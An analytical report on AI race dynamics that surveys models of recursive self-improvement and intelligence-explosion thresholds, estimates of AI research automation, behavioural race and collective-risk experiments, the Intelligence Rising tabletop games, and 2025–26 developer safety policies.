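| 0.8 | 2.5 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 243 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 55 | 90 | 22,026 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 98 | 3,125 | 100,000 | Singularity after 5 years |

If a rival follows the same path six months later and r is 1, the leader always has about 1.6 times the rival's capability. When r is 1.2, the ratio grows from 1.7 after half a year to 7.6 after four years. When r is 0.8, it shrinks from 1.6 to 1.3 over the same period.

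The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord sets it out as follows:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress is slower than exponential, because 1 − β is below 1.

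Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A is its efficiency, the amount of research it gets out of each unit of computing power. With computing power C, the number of researchers is effectively CA. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it. For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6 give r = 1.2, while swapping them gives r = 0.8. Ord notes that this describes an explosion of labour, since A counts how many researchers of the same ability the computers can run and excludes any gain in intelligence.

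The value r = 1 is a threshold but not a tipping point in the strict sense. As in Richardson's arms race, there is no second lasting state beyond the threshold, and growth slows again if r falls back below 1. Crossing the threshold also changes little at first. After five years, A is 87 when r is 0.95 and 315 when r is 1.05, and in the second case the singularity is still 15 years away. The pace k can matter much more. With r at 0.8 but k at 10, A reaches 243 in one year.

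### Why a singularity needs ever shorter generations

In the standard equation, any faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this results from using a power of A. If dA/dt = A log A instead, the growth rate keeps rising and A eventually outgrows every exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Starting from about 2.7, A is 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and over 500 million after three. A singularity occurs only if the total time needed to pass through all levels of A is finite, and for A log A that total is infinite.

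Ord concedes that such cases are rare among smooth equations, but they become the normal case once he accounts for AI improving in steps. A company trains a system, the system helps to build its successor, and the successor starts work only once it is built. If every generation takes the same time, only a limited number fit in before any given date, and each one adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the steps are.

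For example, suppose each generation adds the square of A. Starting at 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. A grows extremely fast but is still finite after any number of generations. In the smooth equation with r = 2 and k = 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each generation lasts one unit, A in the step-by-step model has only reached 2 by then.

The generation time must therefore shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the generations take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length still grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In the earlier example, where each generation takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years, and A goes to infinity even if each generation adds only 1 to it. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total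 and A grows without limit.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements to make unless the model changes too. Better training methods take months, and new chip-making machines take decades. He expects growth to speed up as AI shortens the generations, settle into a faster exponential once they cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

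A minimum generation time can replace a singularity with exponential growth. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, there would be a singularity after 24 months. With it, capability has grown 32-fold by that date and then doubles every month. Such growth is still dangerous, since it multiplies capability by about 4,000 a year. Ord makes the same point with a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

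His results also imply that data from a limited period cannot show whether a singularity lies ahead unless researchers assume a particular equation. For example, if monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A stays finite at every future date, even though the growth looks like an approaching singularity.

The choice of measure causes a similar problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. A system that stopped making mistakes on METR's kinds of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack abilities that those tasks do not require.

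### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The threshold at r = 1 follows mathematically from the equation, but it takes empirical evidence to tell whether AI research is anywhere near it. Forecasts such as *AI 2027* depend on the answer.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure how far AI research is from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress accelerates even when computing power and the number of human researchers stay constant. They draw the feedback loop as quantities connected by arrows and give each arrow a strength, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before. Multiplying these strengths gives the strength of the whole loop, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the result exceeds 1.

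Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index for their estimate, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, and they assume that research effort has grown at the same rate, so each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of effort. A doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

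The actual figure appears to be below 15% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold gain an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

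These are averages since early 2025, and newer systems may contribute more per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation leaves out the loop through revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the research loop cannot yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

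Bottlenecks could stop this feedback loop from getting much stronger. Human labour is one, because AI may do some parts of research well and others badly. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only five times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint.

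Computing power may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and experiments used the rest. A million AI researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody knows whether they must, since researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work at large scale.

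Many algorithmic advances also bring large gains only in large models. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms may therefore have depended on more chips, and would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The need for data could hold back some abilities more than others. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can generate its own attempts and check them, while in biology it often has to wait for laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that acceleration in the near term is more likely in a narrow range of skills than across all skills.

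Growth spurts can also end by themselves. If a training process has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them, making that part free cuts the total cost only by half. Progress looks explosive for a while, then stalls because AI can't improve the other part, even if there is no limit on intelligence.

### Full automation, and why efficiency may decide

Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when AI does all the research. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI systems cost no more to run than today's systems.

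Whether such a workforce would accelerate progress depends on the returns to research, λ/β. Like Ord's r, this ratio passes 1 when λ exceeds β, but the two are otherwise different. Researchers estimate λ/β by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew in the history of several fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of these estimates, including those in the table.

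| Field | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues warn that such estimates may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly during the same years. The estimates may also be too low, because most ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill measure the workforce by counting people who have published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

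Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and nothing else slowed progress, software would be improving ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

The averages behind this are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and the value of λ is suspiciously high. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas with duplicated effort the rate would less than double. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ cannot exceed 1. If λ were 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ/β stayed the same, and would never happen if β stayed at 1.01.

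Tadepalli also questions the assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, arguing that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

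Progress in only one of them eventually stalls. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost for free and then waits for the people who do the others. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so the supply of AI labour does not grow while ideas keep getting harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these quantities to exceed 1:

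Efficiency returns: λη/β

Capability returns: λμ/[(1 − σ)β]

When the technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by μ%. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizon. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, and the lengths of METR's test tasks are typical of research, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for humans. This gives an estimate of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

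Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with input values drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure depends on the ranges used, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The rate at which AI becomes more efficient matters more than all the other inputs together, and published estimates of it also differ the most. One study, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed test score, puts the rate at about 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that help models of every size, implies about 9% a year. Used alone, the higher figure would give efficiency returns of 1.36 and the lower one about 0.1.

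Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck. It also assumes that humans always keep some tasks, so it cannot describe the full automation that Chan and colleagues consider.

### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of how much AI research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. As Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks AI has taken over.

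The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 35% faster. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the real gain may be larger, but the index does not measure that help. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Its *When AI builds itself*, published that June, said that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

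In a newer assessment from November 2026, METR estimated a faster pace, finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to a summary by the organisation Globaia. METR's data included newer, unreleased models, which may partly explain the difference. METR also cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

A doubling in the pace of progress would not show that the loop sustains itself, because the industry's numbers of chips and staff have also been growing severalfold a year. To isolate the loop's effect, researchers would need to know how much AI would speed up progress if those numbers stayed the same.

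OpenAI's evidence is also mixed. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, which was one of its goals on the way to an automated researcher. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and interpreted them as flat. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

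Measures of code show much larger gains than measures of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even on METR's estimate, overall progress only doubled. Some of the extra code may be of little value, and some may be waiting for review or for chips to test it on.

Nearly all these figures come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. In the growth equation, for example, an r of 0.95 and an r of 1.05 produce values of A that differ by only 5% after one year, while published estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient differ more than tenfold.

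## Experiments and strategy games: what people and language models do in a race

The models discussed so far assume a rule for how developers choose. Experiments let people choose for themselves under controlled conditions, though usually for small sums of money. Strategy games give players much more freedom, but they produce stories instead of measurements.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them as rival companies in a race, and told them they were competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes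 nine rounds on average.

The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one if they chose differently. After the race, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

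For a race of exactly nine rounds, simple arithmetic gives the average earnings of players who make the same choice throughout.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If Unsafe players have a 60% chance of losing their payoff, two Safe players each get 50 for the tie and 9 for the rounds, a total of 59. A lone Unsafe player collects 121.6 but keeps it only 40% of the time, for an average of 48.6. Two Unsafe players collect 68 each and also keep it 40% of the time, for an average of 27.2 each.

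At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the rival, so the game is a stag hunt. Choosing Safe requires much more trust in the rival at 60% than at 90%. If a player had to choose once for the whole race, Safe would be the better choice at 60% only if the rival were more than 68% likely to choose it too, while at 90% a likelihood of 3% would be enough.

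From the second round on, real players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both the 60% and 90% levels, and 64% of the time at 10%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their hypotheses that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect the choice. The data supported neither hypothesis. To measure attitude to risk, they had each person pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

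Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version only after the first results came in. Players clearly played less safely in it, but the lower risk may not be the reason. The three versions ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. Once the researchers allowed for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk, they could no longer distinguish the differences between versions from chance.

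### Reacting to the rival

After both hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Exploratory searches like this can suggest an explanation, but researchers then need to test it on new data, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

Most clearly, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The estimated coefficient of about 0.6 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 64% of the time.

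Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading this as cause and effect, since each move depends on everything that both players did before. A player who is inclined to choose Unsafe may provoke his rival into choosing it too. When he then chooses Unsafe again, as he would have done anyway, he appears in the data to be responding to his rival. In their preregistered statistical model, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the coefficient is only 0.28. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

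The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even less certain. After a round in which both players had been Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest the opposite, that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives some support to the rivalry loop in the causal loop diagram, but mainly to the idea that companies answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, and less to the idea that a company takes more risks because it is losing.

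The experiment also cannot show how much unsafe play comes from rivalry, because every player had a rival and every race had the same prize. Some people may have chosen Unsafe merely because it paid more in every round. A control group that developed alone, or one in which second place paid almost as much as first, would have shown the effect of competition.

The stakes were also small. A player who suffered a setback lost a bonus of about £2 but kept the £2 fixed payment for taking part. It is hard to generalise from this to a company director whose career, or life, is at risk. With more at stake, people might be far more careful, or far more eager to win.

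### Why being safe every time fails

At 60%, Safe is stable only if players must stick to one choice. A lone Unsafe player then gets 48.6 in the payoff table, while a Safe one gets 59. If players can switch, one can undermine that stability by choosing Unsafe in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move.

Against a rival who always plays Safe and so never responds to the unsafe opening move, this player takes 9.5 steps in nine rounds and the rival takes 9. The player wins the 100 points and earns another 10.4 from the rounds. Because the player chose Unsafe in only one of the nine rounds, the risk is a ninth of the maximum, or 6.7%. The player's average payoff is therefore about 103, and the rival's is 8.6. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the player would average about 99.

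The paper's evolutionary model includes this strategy, under the name Conditionally Antisocial Safe, and three others. Always Safe and Always Unsafe make the same move every round, while Conditionally Safe starts with a safe move and then copies the other player. Fernández Domingos and Han find that Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10% and 60% risk, the only equilibria consist of players who open with Unsafe, and two such players keep choosing it for the rest of the race. At 90%, the only equilibrium is Conditionally Safe.

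Copying protects a player because it reduces what a rival earns by opening aggressively. When an aggressive opener meets a Conditionally Safe rival, the two take turns being unsafe, and about half of their races end in a tie. The opener earns an average of about 62 over races of random length when the risk is 60%, slightly more than the 59 that two Conditionally Safe players get. When the risk is 90%, the opener earns only about 47.

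But part of the result at 90% comes from an odd rule that players who don't win never face a setback. Against an opponent who is always Unsafe, the Conditionally Safe player is half a step behind after the first round and stays there, so it never wins and is never at risk. Over nine rounds it earns 16.6, whereas two players who are always Unsafe earn 6.8 each. Deliberately coming second is therefore prudent in this game, but it gives no such protection in a race that could end in a global catastrophe.

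This model's fit to the players' behaviour is weak evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing what people did, and they fitted the model to the typical share of unsafe moves at just three risk levels.

Pham and colleagues tested a small language model in a technology race, and it never chose the unsafe option at risk levels where people chose it more than half the time. Language models are much cheaper to test than people, but this one was a poor substitute for them. A result like this applies only to the model and prompts tested, so it doesn't show how companies behave, or how AI agents would behave if companies let them run parts of the race.

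### A loss that everyone shares

In the race game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Researchers who study climate negotiations have tested the opposite case, in which a whole group suffers if its members together do too little. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups would reach a shared target under that threat. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats part of the experiment, describes the rules. Six people each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund that needed €120 by the end. If the group succeeded, everyone kept what they had not paid in. If it failed, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it.

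Only about half the groups succeeded when the risk was 90%. At 50% almost all of them failed, and at 10% all did.

The failures at 10% risk are easy to explain. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20, while one who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €36 on average. At 50%, both choices are worth €20. At 90%, paying nothing is worth only €4, so everyone in a group that failed would have been better off in one that succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that contributions rose when the risk was high, but most groups still missed the target by a small margin, so their players paid nearly the full amount needed and still faced the loss.

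### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's groups knew the total they had to reach. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested what happens when players are less sure of it. The experiment put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15.

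In one version, all players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, they knew only the range, and a computer picked the exact number after they had bought their chips. Before buying, each player announced how many chips they planned to buy, but they didn't have to stick to that number.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
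| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one group reduced the risk slightly | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 and a range of 20, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. Suppose the others are buying enough chips to reach the top of the range if you do your part. Leaving out one expensive chip saves you €1 but loses the €0.05 it would have paid, so you gain €0.95. It also makes the €15 loss more likely. With a range of 10 chips, the chance rises by 10 percentage points, which costs you €1.50 on average, so you do better to buy the chip. With a range of 20, the chance rises by 5 points, which costs only €0.75, so you do better to leave it out. The gain equals the average cost at a range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

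The group would gain by cooperating in every version. Even with the widest range, ten players who bought all their chips would finish with €30 each, including €20 that they could not spend on chips, compared with €16 each if nobody bought any. Uncertainty about the threshold turned the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the average threshold and the size of the loss stayed the same.

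Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that players cooperate about as well when they do not know exactly how bad the disaster would be. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments, an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

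For AI, this suggests that evidence about where the danger starts may do more for cooperation than arguments over how terrible a catastrophe would be. Nobody can currently say, even roughly, at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can move along the edge of safety because they know where it is. Real developers would have to agree on a stopping point while each could plausibly argue that one more step is harmless.

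The same formula raises a serious objection to applying this result to the AI race, because the dividing line grows in proportion to the loss. If missing the threshold cost each player €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158, and cooperation could be stable even with a range from 100 to 200. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would be a much larger loss relative to what developers would give up by holding back. Developers who took that loss seriously might therefore cooperate despite enormous uncertainty. Student games can't show whether developers do take it seriously, because that depends on the developers' own beliefs.

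The climate games also lack a race, since nobody in them wins anything by moving ahead of the group. A player who buys no chips gains a few euros but doesn't threaten anybody's business. The race game has a rival and a prize but no shared disaster. An experiment that combined a race with a shared disaster would come closer to the situation Tan describes, in which fear of a common catastrophe fails to hold anyone back. A simple version would let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings.

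### How many it takes to change a convention

Some safety practices work like conventions. A company might publish test results before a launch because other companies do, and stop when they stop. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examines how large a determined minority has to be to overturn an established convention.

Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes an experiment in which people in ten groups of 20 earned money by agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on one, the researchers' confederates began to push for a different one. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* that any member of a group could meet any other, and that the share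 of confederates differed from group to group.

Minorities below 25% failed to convert their group. Centola told Scientific American (*The 25% Revolution*) that four committed members changed nothing while five converted the whole group, so one more person changed the outcome, as in Granovetter's crowd. He added that activists just short of the threshold see almost no effect and may give up without knowing how close they are.

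A committed quarter of a group can overturn a convention that the other three quarters still follow. One way this can happen is by chance, when someone meets several committed members in a row and tries the new norm, which makes the next person slightly more likely to encounter it. Committed members never switch back, so the group drifts in one direction. Once everyone has switched, the new convention lasts because anyone who departs from it alone loses money, which makes 25% a tipping point in the strict sense.

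There is little reason to expect the same 25% threshold in an AI race. The experiment used only ten groups, so it tested each minority size on very few of them, and Centola and colleagues expect the critical mass to differ between settings. More importantly, the old and new norms were equally good, so people had no reason to prefer either except that others used it. Restraint and racing, by contrast, have different payoffs. In the stag hunt at the start of this report, restraint spreads only if more than two thirds of developers already practise it, and in a prisoner's dilemma no committed minority is large enough to make it spread.

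Percentages are also hard to apply to so few companies. If five companies lead the field, one is 20% of them and two are 40%. The confederates did not care what they earned, whereas a company that held back regardless of the consequences might lose its investors and its best researchers before anyone followed.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The experiments give players a few options, but in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the next decade or so of AI, players can try almost anything. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

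There are usually four teams, two playing the governments of the United States and China and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team decides how to divide its AI research and can take two further actions that it invents, such as imposing a blockade, hiring a rival's engineers or proposing a treaty. It can keep either kind of decision secret. All teams commit to their decisions before learning what the others chose, and a facilitator then works out the consequences, often with dice. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber strength.

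Research advances through four levels. At the highest, a team can build what the game calls radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it has to roll for safety, with better odds if the players have invested in safety research. Several teams often reach this level on the final turn, and each rolls separately. If any system turns out to be unsafe, the game ends badly. If each had an 80% chance of being safe, three deployments would all be safe only 51% of the time.

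According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, companies in the games nearly always start racing when research is public. They talk to governments about the importance of safety while putting most of their own effort into capability. Near the end, they rush to fill the gaps in safety or try to get someone else to pay for it. Governments mostly react to problems caused by the previous generation of AI. In some games, a government passes strong safety measures early on and then turns to other things.

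In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Espionage was also very common, and a late theft could erase a lead a team had built over the whole game. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams did sign one, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Games went better when players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had reached the highest level, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such pauses less realistic.

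Some of this may come from the rules rather than the players. The designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first, so it is not very surprising that governments end up reacting. The teams also have victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The designers made technical progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, though real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than they had thought.

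The final turn is another problem, because a team that breaks a treaty then has no later turns in which to suffer for it. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this by ending their races at random. In Intelligence Rising, the approaching end of the game may explain some of the late treachery and haste, as well as some teams' refusal to wait. Players who have spent hours building an AI system may also just want to see what happens when they switch it on.

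The way the evidence was collected also calls for caution. The observations come from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran the sessions, decided what the players' actions led to and then wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, so their account of the rest depends largely on memory. To add structure, a fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, sent each of them the forms from his own games. Each facilitator listed his answers to three questions separately, and the group then sorted the answers into clusters. Answering separately helps prevent one person from dominating the discussion, but it does not protect against a bias that all three share, and they had been exchanging impressions for years.

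Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about most of these limits, but they rarely give counts, so a reader cannot tell how many "quite a few games" is. They also say that running the game made them more worried about a military conflict over AI, which is understandable, but the facilitators had shaped the stories that worried them.

The players were not typical either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people are concerned about AI risk. This weakens some findings. For example, the facilitators remark that the Chinese government usually seemed at least as careful about safety as the American one. But the players came mostly from Europe and the United States, and no game on the facilitators' list took place in China, so the facilitators were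 observing how Western players imagine Chinese leaders.

For other findings it is a strength. People who worry about AI risk are presumably more willing than most to wait, yet they still deployed every time. Their concern cannot explain that result, though the clock and the victory conditions may have contributed to it.

A game like this can also reveal moves that a modeller has left out. A firm that falls behind in Fudenberg and Koh's model can speed up, slow down or hope that the leader waits. It cannot hack the leader, ask its government to blockade Taiwan's chip exports or start a war, but players of Intelligence Rising did all of these. If a losing state might attack, a large lead is dangerous for the leader too, and a promise to let the other side keep its independence may matter as much as a promise to slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see such guarantees as critical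 to a good outcome, partly because players who expected to lose their independence had little reason to let the winner finish.

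## The race of 2025 and 2026 as a test of the models

In Intelligence Rising, no team that was about to deploy its AI ever agreed to wait. Two real companies held back in 2026, though never for long. Such events can test a model only if different events would have counted against it. The rivalry loop, in which one developer's speed reduces another's safety work, would be in doubt if developers set their safety rules without regard to rivals. The balancing loop, in which accidents lead to restraint, would be in doubt if serious accidents slowed nobody.

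### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards its models need. Since April 2025, a clause in it has let OpenAI adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause makes it written policy that one developer's conduct can affect another's safety work, but the last condition limits the damage. If two developers both had such a clause and obeyed it, neither could have weaker safeguards than the other, so a downward spiral would need at least one developer without the clause.

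Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in the February 2026 version, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule resembles a result from Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which a firm whose rival always races can reduce the risk only while it is ahead.

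Both policies support the rivalry loop, but permitting a safeguard to be lowered is weaker evidence than actually lowering it. A company's policies can also be a poor guide to its conduct. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, starting in the same month it dropped its promise to pause. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

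Almost 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, also describe this pressure. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories know the pressure at first hand, but it is also their employers' usual reason for not slowing down. Amodei himself writes of a "race to the bottom", and testimony from people who already think in a theory's terms is not independent evidence that the theory is true.

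Rivals were close enough to worry about each other. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines many tests into one index. The table shows four launches from November 2026, with scores from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) and Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026).

| Date | Developer | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
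| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |

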